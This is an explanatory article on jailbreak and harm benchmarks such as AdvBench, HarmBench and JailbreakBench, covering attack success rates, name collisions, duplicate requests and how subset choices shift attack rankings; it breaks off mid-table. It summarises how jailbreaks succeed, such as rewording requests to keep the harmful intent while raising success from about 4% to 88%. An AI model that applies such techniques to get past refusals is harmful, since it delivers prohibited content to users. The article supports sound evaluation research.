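# Name collisions, forks and silent variants among jailbreak and harm benchmarks

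## What harm benchmarks measure and how two versions can differ

Companies that build chatbots train their language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. People write some jailbreaks by hand and use programs to search for others. In both cases, the user is trying to "circumvent safety mechanisms through crafted prompts or other techniques" (*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, 2026).

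A harm benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests, usually with a scoring rule, that researchers give a model to see how often it refuses. Each item is called a behavior, and it describes or asks for something the model should not do. Commonly used benchmarks are short, with 100 to 500 requests according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025).

The result of running a harm benchmark is a percentage, and people compare these percentages across papers. The comparison is sound only if the papers used the same version of the benchmark. Suppose one paper reports that an attack succeeded on 90% of a benchmark called AdvBench, and another reports 60% for a rival attack. Most readers will conclude that the first attack is stronger, even though the two papers may well not have used the same AdvBench. Benchmarks of this kind share names, circulate in shortened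 and edited versions, and are sometimes included in one another.

### Four benchmarks that papers still build on

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench to measure how well the paper's automated attack worked. The paper describes two parts: 500 harmful strings that the attacker tries to make a model output exactly, and 500 harmful behaviors written as instructions, where any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success.

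Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work and judged them "essentially incomparable across papers". In response, they built *HarmBench*, which has 510 behaviors in several parts and one common testing procedure.

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) cared most about reproducibility, so they published the attack prompts along with 100 harmful behaviors, scoring code and a public leaderboard. They also paired each harmful behavior with a harmless one on the same topic, to catch models that refuse too much.

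In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) suspected that researchers were exaggerating how well jailbreaks work. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts in six categories. It scores each response from 0 to 1 on how much useful harmful information it contains, whereas most earlier work used a yes-or-no score.

All four are old for the field, but papers from 2026 still use them. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, tested models on AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and counted more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents HarmBench as the remedy for fragmented evaluation. Even published counts of AdvBench's behaviors differ. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*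 repeats the figure of 500, while Golchin and Wetter count 520.

### From behavior to score

A test starts with a behavior from the list. The researcher either sends it to the model as it stands or first applies an attack, which alters the request or adds text to it. A judge then decides whether the model's response counts as a success for the attacker. The judge can be a simple rule that looks for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model, or a person. Judges disagree, sometimes badly, about the same response.

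Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J that takes the response R and the original request P, before any attack changed it, and returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate (ASR) over a list of n behaviors is then

ASR = (1/n) × [J(R₁, P₁) + J(R₂, P₂) + … + J(Rₙ, Pₙ)]

or in words, the number of behaviors that the judge counts as successes, divided by the number of behaviors on the list.

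Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is a little misleading, because the rate usually counts goals achieved rather than individual attacks. A researcher who tries each behavior many times can count it as a success if any one attempt works. If a behavior succeeds on one try in a hundred, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries, the number used in one published comparison, is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Mazeika and colleagues instead define the rate for a single behavior as the share of test cases that elicit it. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, finds no clear and specific method for measuring ASR across the field.

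The refusal rate is simpler. It is the share of requests that the model declines. A high rate is what the developer wants on harmful requests, but on harmless ones it is a fault, called over-refusal. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to test for this fault, with 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. They note that a model that refuses everything is perfectly harmless but also useless. *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a system for applying safety policies, still treats XSTest as the test for over-refusal.

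A model's refusal rate on harmless requests depends on what counts as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues separate full refusals from partial ones, in which the model objects and then answers some or all of the question. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, so its refusal rate was either 38% or nearly 60%.

Suppose a model is tested on ten harmful behaviors. It refuses six and answers four. The judge finds harmful content in three of the answers, and the fourth is rambling and useless. The ASR is 3/10, or 30%, and the refusal rate is 6/10, or 60%. These do not add up to 100% because the rambling answer was neither a refusal nor a success. Such answers are common enough to matter. When Souly and colleagues reran one published jailbreak, they found the outputs generally vacuous or incoherent. If the same model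 also declines two of ten harmless requests, its refusal rate on those is 20%, and for harmless requests a lower rate is better.

### The list is part of the measurement

The sum in the formula runs over P₁ to Pₙ, so the score depends on the list of behaviors as well as on the model, the attack and the judge. Changing the list can change the score even when the other three stay fixed.

In the ten-item example, suppose somebody wants to save money and keeps only five behaviors. If those five happen to include all three successes, the ASR doubles to 60%. If they include none of them, it drops to zero. The model has not become any more or less safe. In general, if a selection keeps a share k of the items, then

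ASR(full list) = k × ASR(kept items) + (1 − k) × ASR(dropped items)

and the selection gives the same score as the full list only if the dropped items would have given that score too.

Selecting prompts at random would solve this on average, but with lists this short, any one selection can still give a score well off the underlying rate. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes on 150 prompts, where the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Researchers also often do not pick at random. Beyer and colleagues report that they test on fewer items partly because of limited computing resources, but also because they prefer harder items or want to filter out poor ones. Those last two reasons bias the score. Repeated prompts affect it too, since a request that appears five times in slightly different words counts five times in the average. This is a concern for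 AdvBench, which has many near-duplicates.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a reported ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds on a request drawn from a wider population of harmful goals, with the benchmark serving as a sample of that population. Before comparing two scores, one should check that the two underlying probabilities are comparable, and then that each list and each judge measures its probability well. They liken the usual practice to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unacceptable however large the trial.

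Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier evaluation that used 160 prompts, sorted into categories from AI companies' usage policies. It reported success rates above 80% for political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy forbade political activities. They read the ten prompts in that category and judged that complying with one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. A high score on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe, because the model may only have answered questions it was allowed to answer.

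The effect can also go in the opposite direction. When Chao and colleagues ran the established GCG attack on JailbreakBench, it scored somewhat lower than in earlier reports. They attributed this mainly to harder behaviors and a stricter judge. That is plausible, but readers cannot separate the two causes using the overall scores, because the list and the judge changed together. An ASR is therefore incomplete unless the list is identified.

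### Six ways for versions to diverge

Two sets of behaviors that a reader might take for the same benchmark can come apart in six ways.

1. In a name collision, two unrelated datasets carry the same or nearly the same name. The year before AdvBench appeared, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, released a collection called Advbench, made up of text-classification datasets for jobs such as spam detection.
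2. A subset is a selection of a benchmark's items. It may be official, in which case people usually call it a split, or the authors of one paper may have made it for themselves. Zou and colleagues report some of their own AdvBench results on 100 behaviors and others on 388.
3. Maintainers revise their own benchmarks, adding, removing or correcting items. Röttger and colleagues give 250 as the number of safe prompts in XSTest, yet one sentence in their results section has 200, possibly a leftover from an earlier version.
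4. An edited copy, or fork, is a copy that somebody has altered and then maintained or used separately. Copies are easy to come by: the OffSecML Wiki, a site on the security of machine learning, sends readers to a dataset on a personal account with the name "xstest-v2-copy". Whether that one differs from the original is something a user would have to check.
5. Translation or rewording keeps the harmful goal and changes the text. Golchin and Wetter reworded AdvBench requests while preserving their intent, and the mean ASR across ten models went from 3.86% to 87.54%.
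6. Recombination produces a derived benchmark, which has its own name but takes some items from earlier ones. Of the 100 harmful behaviors in JailbreakBench, 18 come from AdvBench, 27 come from HarmBench and a 2023 competition that fed into it, and 55 are new.

These affect the formula differently. A subset, or a revision that adds or removes items, changes which items the sum runs over. Rewording can leave n and every goal unchanged, but it changes the text the model reads, and Golchin and Wetter's figures show that this can matter more than anything else on the list. A name collision can change what counts as success. An attack on Chen and colleagues' Advbench succeeds when a classifier puts a message in the wrong category, which doesn't involve a model refusing anything.

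Recombination seems the least misleading of the six, since a new name at least gives readers a reason to check. But recombined benchmarks can overlap. Like JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT takes some of its content from AdvBench (about 10%), so if a paper tests a model on all three, agreement among the scores is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

Most of these changes have legitimate reasons, such as a small budget, a faulty item or the need to test in languages other than English. The problem is the silent variant, a changed version that a paper reports under the original name without saying what changed. Beyer and colleagues found that papers often document their selections poorly or not at all. To detect a silent variant, readers need the lineage of the items, a record of where each one came from and how it was later changed. JailbreakBench provides the first half of that record, with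 a field naming the source in every row of its list of harmful behaviors.

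## Two datasets called AdvBench, and other shared names

Chen and colleagues released Advbench in 2022, and Zou and colleagues released AdvBench in 2023. The names differ only in the capitalization of the "b", which most search boxes ignore. Both groups tested attacks on language models and reported an attack success rate. The datasets otherwise have very little in common, and anyone who confuses them sends readers to the wrong data.

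### Fooling a filter and jailbreaking a chatbot

Advbench (Chen) is for testing classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as spam and not spam. Chen and colleagues surveyed earlier attacks on classifiers and found that most of the work used tasks unrelated to security, such as judging whether a review is positive. They chose five detection tasks where real attackers have a reason to evade the classifier, and collected two existing datasets for each.

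The misinformation task is to tell trustworthy news from hoaxes, propaganda and satire, so an article from *The Onion* counts as untrusted. Disinformation here means product reviews that are unverified or written by a computer. The toxicity task uses tweets and Wikipedia comments, and the spam task uses two collections of e-mail. The sensitive information task is to spot confidential material in e-mails from the energy company Enron.

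Chen and colleagues also edited the datasets they collected by removing duplicates, splitting some datasets into new training and test portions, and merging categories. One set of tweets originally had three labels (hate speech, offensive but not hateful, and normal) but has two in Advbench (Chen), so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

Write f for the classifier, x for the original text and y for its correct category. The classifier starts out right, so f(x) = y. An attack that turns x into x* succeeds when

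f(x*) ≠ y

Comparing the classifier's output with the correct label shows whether the classifier was fooled. Chen and colleagues also require the altered text to convey what the attacker wanted to say, and they consider this as important as fooling the classifier.

In AdvBench (Zou), the model under test writes the harmful text itself. The harmful strings range from 3 to 44 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a mean of 16. For the harmful behaviors, Zou and colleagues note that deciding what counts as a reasonable attempt may take human judgment.

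| | Advbench (Chen) | AdvBench (Zou) |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2023 |
| Contents | Ten labeled text datasets for five detection tasks | 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviors, by the paper's own count |
| Model under test | A classifier, such as a spam filter | A chat model trained to refuse |
| An attack succeeds when | The classifier picks the wrong category | The model outputs the exact string, or makes a reasonable attempt at the behavior |
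| Main score | ASR | ASR |

The two datasets are easy to mix up because their subject matter overlaps. Both include misinformation and various kinds of abuse. Both papers also criticize earlier work for testing attacks on sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Zou and colleagues gave two existing benchmarks as examples, but Advbench (Chen) was not one of them, so they may not have known that the name was taken.

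However, scores on the two datasets do not mean the same thing. When Chen and colleagues ran an existing attack called BERT-Attack on their collection, its ASR was 2.2% on one of the spam datasets and 90.3% on one of the sensitive-information datasets. Somebody who reads "90% ASR on Advbench" without context cannot tell whether an attacker got confidential e-mails past a filter or got a chatbot to explain how to commit fraud.

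### Researchers still use both

The 2022 collection is still in use. In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) used Advbench (Chen) to test a new attack on classifiers. They randomly drew 1,000 test texts from each of the eight datasets in four of its five tasks. The attack's ASR ranged from 0.7% on one spam dataset to 54.6% on one sensitive-information dataset.

*Q-FAKER* tests on a subset of Advbench (Chen), but its description of the subset is slightly inconsistent. The introduction lists misinformation among the four tasks, while the experiments use sensitive information instead. Na and colleagues do distinguish between the two AdvBenches. They cite Zou's paper as an example of work on chatbots and explicitly say that their own work is about classifiers.

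Papers also use AdvBench (Zou). *ALTSTEER* (2026), which presents a method for steering models toward constructive alternatives to refusal, describes it as 520 "adversarial harmful instructions". *Behind the Mask* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, describes it as "520 adversarial prompts".

Both descriptions use the word "adversarial", probably in part because of the dataset's name, but it is a little misleading. The behaviors in AdvBench (Zou) are plain requests with no attack added. When Zou and colleagues sent 388 of them to GPT-3.5 unchanged, the ASR was 1.8%. When they added their attacks and counted a behavior as a success if any one attack worked, the ASR was 86.6%. A reader who believes the list already contains attacks could mistake a model's refusal of the plain requests for evidence that it resists jailbreaks.

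### Two papers that cite the wrong AdvBench

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether moderation filters catch jailbreaks that get past the model. They pooled prompts from five benchmarks, including one they call "AdvBench50" and credit to Chen et al., 2022. Their reference list entry for that citation is the paper on attacking classifiers.

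This is almost certainly a mistake. The pool consists of harmful prompts, which are unlikely to come from a dataset of news articles, beauty-product reviews and Enron e-mails. Xin and colleagues also knew Zou's paper, which they cite for an attack and for some of their harm categories. They most likely used the right data and cited the wrong paper.

If so, their results are unaffected, but a reader who wants to reproduce the pool will not find the prompts in the cited collection. Citing Zou's paper instead would only partly help, because more than one selection of 50 behaviors from AdvBench (Zou) is in circulation, and the reader could not tell from that paper which one was used.

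Shen, Cheng and colleagues make the same slip in *Rapid Optimization for Jailbreaking LLMs via Subconscious Exploitation and Echopraxia*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper. They mention a comparison across "520 toxic queries" and cite Chen's paper for them. A few pages later, they describe the same list as AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful queries, and cite Zou's paper.

A careful reader can tell from the number 520 and the second citation that the dataset is AdvBench (Zou). Someone reading quickly might mistake "520 toxic queries" for a sample of tweets from Advbench (Chen), since toxicity is one of its five tasks.

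These two documented cases don't show how common the error is. Both papers cite Zou's work correctly elsewhere, so a count of papers that cite Zou, like the one by Golchin and Wetter, would still include them. Chen's paper, meanwhile, gains two citations unrelated to its data.

### How a wrong credit spreads

One plausible cause is the difference between the two papers' abstracts. Chen's abstract names Advbench three times and Zou's never mentions AdvBench, so someone who searches titles and abstracts for the name will find the 2022 paper and miss the 2023 one. They could mistake the 2022 paper for the one they want because its abstract is also about adversarial attacks on language models.

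A wrong citation can then spread by copying. Most authors in this field keep their references in a file with one entry per work and cite each entry by a short key. They often take entries from a colleague's file or an earlier paper. The citation software checks that the key exists and formats the citation, but it cannot check that the entry matches the dataset. A reviewer who sees a real paper with "adversarial" in its title has little reason to open it.

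Neither paper contains evidence of how its mistake came about, and the two mistakes may be independent. Pasted references do leave traces, though. Na and colleagues, who use Advbench (Chen) correctly, have a harmless duplicate in their reference list, where Chen's paper appears as both 2022a and 2022b with the same title and page numbers.

Library catalogues can also introduce wrong credits. TIB, a German national library for science and technology, runs a data catalogue with at least two records for AdvBench (Zou), both created on December 16, 2024. The recommended citation in one is Cao, Cao and Chen (2024), *AdvBench dataset*, and in the other it is Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), *AdvBench*. Both groups had only used the data in their experiments. Neither citation includes Zou. The two Chens are different people, and neither is the Chen of 2022.

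Each record has its own DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to papers and datasets, which will make a copied citation seem more reliable than it is. The record for Cao and colleagues describes 60 instructions taken from AdvBench, but it has the title of the whole dataset, and its homepage field links to the paper on Meta's Llama 2 model. The record for Hu and colleagues at least links to a page under "llm-attacks", the name under which Zou's group published its code.

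Leaderboards make the datasets harder to tell apart, because they reduce a paper to a dataset name and a number. Wizwand, a site that lists the best published results, has separate rows for "AdvBench", "Advbench", "AdvBench 50", "AdvBench 50 examples", "AdvBench Sub" and "AdvBench 150 Harmful Behaviors", among others. The "Advbench" row uses Chen's spelling but reports a safety score, so it probably concerns AdvBench (Zou), and capitalization is evidently not a reliable way to tell which dataset somebody used.

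The listing shows no sign that results from Advbench (Chen) have been mixed in, but a program that ignored capitals and matched on "Advbench" and "ASR" could easily file the 54.6% from *Q-FAKER* with jailbreak results. The site's numbers already need care. Wizwand gives one ASR on AdvBench as 7,827, presumably 78.27% without its decimal point. It lists the best ASR for jailbreak attacks on AdvBench as 0 in one row and 26.7 in another, though an ASR of 0 means the attack never worked.

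### Other shared names, and when they matter

Some name collisions are harmless because nobody would confuse the datasets in practice. AIR-Bench is the name of a safety benchmark for language models, a benchmark for models that process audio, and a benchmark for search and retrieval. If a paper on speech recognition reports an AIR-Bench score, its readers can tell which benchmark was used, though people who see only a table of scores may not.

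SafeBench is a harder case. One dataset of that name is a set of 500 queries released with FigStep, an attack on models that accept images as well as text. Another is a later framework for evaluating the safety of the same kind of model, and a third is a platform for testing self-driving cars. Context rules out the driving platform but doesn't distinguish the other two, since both concern harmful requests to models that can read images. In a paper about such models, "we evaluate on SafeBench" is ambiguous without a citation or the number of items.

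Near-identical names cause trouble mainly for software. MaliciousInstruct and MaliciousInstructions are different datasets, as are HarmfulQ and HarmfulQA. Each longer name begins with the shorter one, so a simple text search for HarmfulQ also returns every mention of HarmfulQA. *ALTSTEER* avoids the problem by giving a citation (Huang et al., 2024) and a size (100 prompts) for MaliciousInstruct. Wizwand uses a third form, "Malicious Instruct", in a row that combines the dataset with 50 items from AdvBench.

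A shared stem can also correctly indicate that one dataset derives from another. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreak research, describes how Niu and colleagues built AdvBench-M by sorting the harmful behaviors in AdvBench (Zou) into eight categories and pairing each with relevant images.

JailbreakBench and JailBreakV-28K appear to come from different groups, but *Behind the Mask* attributes them to the same one. After describing JailbreakBench, it mentions "larger variants or related benchmarks developed by the same group" and gives JailBreakV, with around 28,000 test cases, as the example. However, it cites Chao et al. for JailbreakBench and Luo et al. for JailBreakV, and none of JailbreakBench's twelve authors is called Luo. The similar names probably explain the apparent error.

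This error is more serious than a misplaced credit. A reader who takes JailBreakV for a larger JailbreakBench will expect it to contain the same 100 harmful behaviors, and perhaps use the same judge. If a model scored 10% on JailbreakBench and 40% on JailBreakV, that reader would think it got worse as the test grew. But the two scores come from separate lists, and JailBreakV involves images.

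## The 520 requests of AdvBench and the many selections of 50

Citing the right AdvBench identifies the dataset a paper used, but not the requests taken from it. Some researchers run all 520 requests in AdvBench (Zou), while many others run only 50, and not always the same 50. This variation is largely due to how Zou's group made the list.

### How a model wrote the requests

Zou and colleagues wrote 50 harmful behaviors by hand and generated more with Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored. They presumably chose this chat model because it lacks the usual refusals. In each round, they gave it five randomly chosen handwritten behaviors as examples and asked for ten new ones. They produced the harmful strings the same way, starting from 100 handwritten ones.

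This procedure makes repetition likely. At ten behaviors a round, 500 behaviors take 50 rounds. Each handwritten behavior has a one-in-ten chance of being used as an example in a given round, so it appears in about five rounds, and the model writes about 50 behaviors with it in the prompt. Zou and colleagues describe no step that shows the model its output from earlier rounds or removes repeats at the end.

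The repetition was not a serious flaw for AdvBench's original purpose, which was to show that one attack could work on a wide range of requests that models normally refuse. It matters more now that other researchers use the list to rank attacks and models that differ by only a few percentage points.

### 500 or 520?

Zou's paper reports 500 behaviors, but the released list has 520. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on multi-turn jailbreaks, treats this as a discrepancy. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* instead describes "iterative updates" that brought the benchmark to 520 instructions and 574 harmful strings.

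The survey cites no source for those updates. They are possible, since Zou and colleagues did expect that the benchmark might need adjusting as developers changed what their models refuse. But any expansion must have come early. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, already counted 520 requests in October 2023, within months of the benchmark's release. (This is the paper that introduced an attack called PAIR. Its first author, Patrick Chao, later led JailbreakBench too.)

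It seems more likely that 500 was always a rounded count of the behaviors. Rounding is a weaker explanation for the strings, where the gap is 74. An early copy of the file with exactly 500 behaviors would show that the list grew, but neither Feng and colleagues nor the survey points to one.

The list that people download has 520 requests. Leaving out 20 of them cannot change a score much. If an attack succeeds on 450 of 500 requests, its ASR is 90%, and including the other 20 would give an ASR between 86.5% and 90.4%. The wrong count is mostly a nuisance to readers, who cannot tell whether somebody dropped 20 requests or copied the number from Zou's paper. In a single paragraph, Chao and colleagues count 520 requests and then describe their own selection as 50 of the 500.

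### Most requests have a near-twin

Chao and colleagues also found that 24 of the 520 requests (4.6%) ask for instructions for building a bomb, so a model's handling of bomb requests alone can move its ASR by almost five points.

Golchin and Wetter measured the repetition across the whole list. They used a small language model to turn each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared every pair of requests by cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v, this is

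similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where the top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in exactly the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. Golchin and Wetter then set a threshold and called a request duplicated if at least one other request in the dataset reached it.

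Over 11% of AdvBench (Zou) counts as duplicated at a similarity threshold of 0.99, where the texts are almost exact copies. The share rises to over 45% at 0.95 and over 70% at 0.9. At 0.85, only about 11% of the requests are still unique.

These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison, because there is no agreed threshold for "too similar". Golchin and Wetter ran the same test on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. They randomly sampled 520 problems to match the size of AdvBench, since an item in a larger dataset is more likely to have a match. At a threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of the math problems were unique.

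Golchin and Wetter call this a lenient baseline because math word problems would be expected to vary less than real attacks. That is debatable, since each word problem has its own story, names and numbers, while AdvBench requests are single sentences that often open with the same few words. Short sentences with a common opening will have similar embeddings even when their goals differ. Golchin and Wetter picked an embedding model that they expected to suffer less from this effect, but it probably still accounts for part of the gap.

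AdvBench is unusually repetitive, even for a harm benchmark. HarmBench makes a fairer comparison because it also consists of harmful requests. At the same threshold of 0.85, Golchin and Wetter found that 16% of the 200 HarmBench requests they tested were duplicated, against about 89% of AdvBench. HarmBench's smaller sample explains little of the difference, because a GSM8K sample of 200 had only slightly fewer duplicates than one of 520.

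For their own tests of models, Golchin and Wetter grouped the requests that matched at 0.9 and kept one at random from each group, which left 207 of the 520. If just over 70% of the requests had a match, the groups must have averaged six or seven requests.

They argue that each group amounts to one malicious goal, so a model's answer to any one member is enough to test it. This goes a little too far, because two requests with the same goal can get different answers. When Zou and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5, one of them took the behaviors that had failed and spent up to 30 seconds rewording each. Nearly all of them then succeeded, often after a change as small as replacing "Generate instructions" with "Create a tutorial". Near-duplicates can therefore show how wording affects a model's answers, but an ASR that counts them as separate goals will make a test look broader than it was.

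### Why researchers cut the list

The most obvious reason to use fewer requests is to reduce the number of queries a test takes. In Chao and colleagues' experiments, Zou's attack needed about 256,000 queries per request. At that rate, a test on 50 requests takes 12.8 million queries and a test on all 520 takes about 133 million.

The number of tests also multiplies when researchers try many attacks on many models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* page hosts results for six models, 113 attack programs and 50 AdvBench requests, which makes 33,900 combinations, each with a verdict from GPT-4. Using all 520 requests would have made 352,560.

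Chao and colleagues gave a different reason for cutting the list to 50, which was to remove duplicates and some requests they considered out of scope. This is a good reason, and it favors choosing by hand over drawing at random. A random 50 will contain 2.3 bomb requests on average, and about 69% of such draws will contain at least two. Golchin and Wetter warn more generally that a random selection can draw heavily on a single group of near-duplicates, which can make results from subsets misleading.

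A list without duplicates measures something slightly different from the full list. The ASR on all 520 is the share of requests that succeed, and bomb requests count 24 times because the uncensored model happened to write 24 of them. The ASR on a list with one request per goal is closer to the share of goals that succeed, which is usually what people want to know. Neither weighting reflects how often real users make each kind of request.

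### Which 50?

Chao and colleagues describe their 50 requests as a representative subset that covers the scope of the full list. They chose the subset by judgment and do not define "out of scope" or give a rule for selecting the same 50 from the 520, so anyone who wants to use the subset has to copy it.

People do copy it. In *For Research Purpose Only*, He and Li (2026) test their attack on "the representative 50-behavior subset", which they call AdvBench-50, and cite three earlier papers for the choice, including Chao and colleagues. Their wording suggests that the 2023 selection had become a standard dataset by 2026. The name "AdvBench-50" also nearly collides with Xin and colleagues' "AdvBench50". The two may well be the same 50 requests, but readers can't check because Xin and colleagues' citation is mistaken.

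"Representative" is a confusing word for this selection. In statistics, a representative sample has roughly the same make-up as the whole, so it would include two or three bomb requests, while a selection meant to minimize duplicates would include fewer. Another group picking "50 representative requests" could reasonably follow either meaning and get a different list.

In *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) shuffled all 520 requests instead of picking some by hand. They published the random seed, the starting number needed to repeat the shuffle. They used the first 100 requests to prepare their attack and the next 150 as three separate tests of 50. This procedure is better than most, but a reader also needs to know which software did the shuffling, because different programs produce different orders from the same seed.

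Testing on three sets also showed how much the choice of 50 requests can matter. For one rival attack, the ASR had a standard deviation of 23 points across the three sets. Most papers that use 50 requests report results for only one set, which hides this variation.

The simplest rule is to take requests from the top of the file, as Zou and colleagues did when they tested attacks on the first 100 behaviors. Anyone with the same file can reproduce this selection, but neighboring requests may be related. If the file keeps the order the model wrote them in, the first 50 come from about five rounds of generation, and each round drew on only five examples.

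These rules produce lists with little in common. Two independent random selections of 50 from 520 share about five requests on average. A reader could also confuse these lists with another set of 50, the behaviors that Zou and colleagues wrote by hand to start the process.

Some selections don't have 50 requests, or end up with fewer than they started with. Cao and colleagues use 60 instructions, and the library record for their work doesn't include a rule for choosing them. The Stanford AIMS Lab page describes 50 requests but lists 48 items. According to the page, unclear verdicts were left out, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, since each request had 678 chances to get a clear verdict. The software may have merged requests with identical text.

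### Versions of AdvBench in use

The table below lists a dozen uses of AdvBench (Zou), most from 2025 and 2026. They are not a random sample, so they show the range of researchers' choices but not how common each one is.

| Source | Year | Requests used | How the researchers chose them | What a reader needs to rebuild the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 2023 | 100, 125 or 388, depending on the test | First 100 for one test; no rule given for the others | The released file, for the first 100 only |
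| Chao and colleagues | 2023 | 50 | By hand, to reduce duplicates and out-of-scope requests | The list itself, from the authors' code |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2024 | 510 | All except 10 used in training or validation | The 10 exclusions |
| Cao and colleagues | 2024 | 60 | No rule in the library record | The list itself |
| Stanford AIMS Lab | Undated | 50, stored as 48 | No rule on the results page | The items on the results page |
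| Xin and colleagues | 2025 | 50 | Unclear, because the citation leads to Advbench (Chen) | The list itself |
| Shen and colleagues | 2025 | 520 | Whole list | The released file |
| Golchin and Wetter | 2026 | 207 | One at random from each group of near-duplicates | The random picks |
| Feng and colleagues | 2026 | 520 | Whole list, including requests used in training | The released file and the training split |
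| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | Three sets of 50 | Shuffle with a published seed | The released file and the shuffling software |
| He and Li | 2026 | 50 | The "representative" subset from earlier papers | The list from one of those papers |
| Wu and colleagues | 2026 | 520 | Whole list | The released file |

The whole list is the easiest version to identify, and it also helps in comparing attacks. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses AdvBench because all the attacks it compares with its own had used it. It runs those attacks itself on the same 520 requests, so the choice of requests cannot explain the differences in its results. Running them again is much safer than copying a rival's score from a paper that may have used only 50 requests.

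Two papers that both used all 520 requests may still have run different tests, because some methods train on some of the requests before the test. Feng and colleagues trained their attack on a random 80% of AdvBench, or 416 requests, and then reported most results on the full 520. They did this so that every attack in the comparison would be tested on the same list, which is understandable, but it means their attack had already trained on four-fifths of the requests behind those results.

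By contrast, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game*, left out the 10 requests they had used to train or validate their defense and tested on the other 510. Zou and colleagues (2023) had also reported separate scores for the 25 behaviors they used to build an attack and for 100 held-out behaviors. For a method that learns from the requests, the remaining 510 are a better test than all 520, though a reader who sees only the counts would probably trust 520 more because it is the complete benchmark.

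## The same attacks scored on 520 requests and on 50

Scores on all 520 requests and scores on 50 usually come from different papers, which also use different models, judges and settings. Two papers allow a cleaner comparison because each reports the same attacks on both lists. *FlipAttack* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares its new attack with 15 earlier ones on eight models. *Sugar-Coated Poison* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares its own attack with 14 others, including FlipAttack, on up to six models.

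Five models appear in both papers: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral 8x22B. Their scores can show how changing the list of requests affects a score, but they are weak evidence of how safe chatbots are today, because all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

Both papers use GPT-4 as the main judge, rating each response from 1 to 10, where 10 means the response fully carries out the harmful request. Liu and colleagues checked several judges on 300 responses that three human experts had labeled. GPT-4's verdicts matched the experts' majority vote on 90.3% of them, while checking for a list of refusal phrases matched it on 56%. On all 520 requests, the ArtPrompt attack's average success rate across the eight models is 5.44% with GPT-4 as the judge and 63.52% with the refusal phrases. Changing the judge could therefore easily affect scores much more than changing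 the list of requests.

Wu, Xiong and colleagues probably carried over their scores for 13 earlier attacks from the earlier paper. Both papers report these attacks on the same five models, which makes 65 scores on each list of requests, and all 130 scores match to two decimal places. One shared score is 59.68% for Chao and colleagues' PAIR attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. That score is impossible with 520 requests, since 310 successes would be 59.62% and 311 would be 59.81%, so some requests probably got no verdict. Two groups running their own tests would be unlikely to get the same odd figure. If the scores were carried over, the later paper doesn't confirm the earlier one's results for these attacks.

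The 50 requests in *FlipAttack* are almost certainly the ones that Chao and colleagues picked by hand. *FlipAttack* says it follows *Tree of Attacks* (2023), which credits its 50 requests to Chao's group. *Graph of Attacks* (2025) also uses this selection.

Wu, Xiong and colleagues criticize two common selections, the first 50 requests in the file and the 50 that a toxicity classifier scores highest. They then report results on their own selection of 50 without saying which requests it contains. If they copied the scores for earlier attacks from *FlipAttack*, those scores are for Chao's selection, while the scores for their own attack could be for a different one.

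### Which rankings changed

The table shows each attack's average ASR over the five shared models. The published averages for FlipAttack and Sugar-Coated Poison also include DeepSeek R1, which has no scores for the other attacks, so the figures here leave it out.

| Attack | ASR on 520 (%) | ASR on 50 (%) | Rank on 520 | Rank on 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar-Coated Poison | 84.67 | 84.40 | 1 | 1 |
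| FlipAttack | 79.23 | 79.60 | 2 | 2 |
| ReNeLLM | 45.62 | 42.40 | 3 | 4 |
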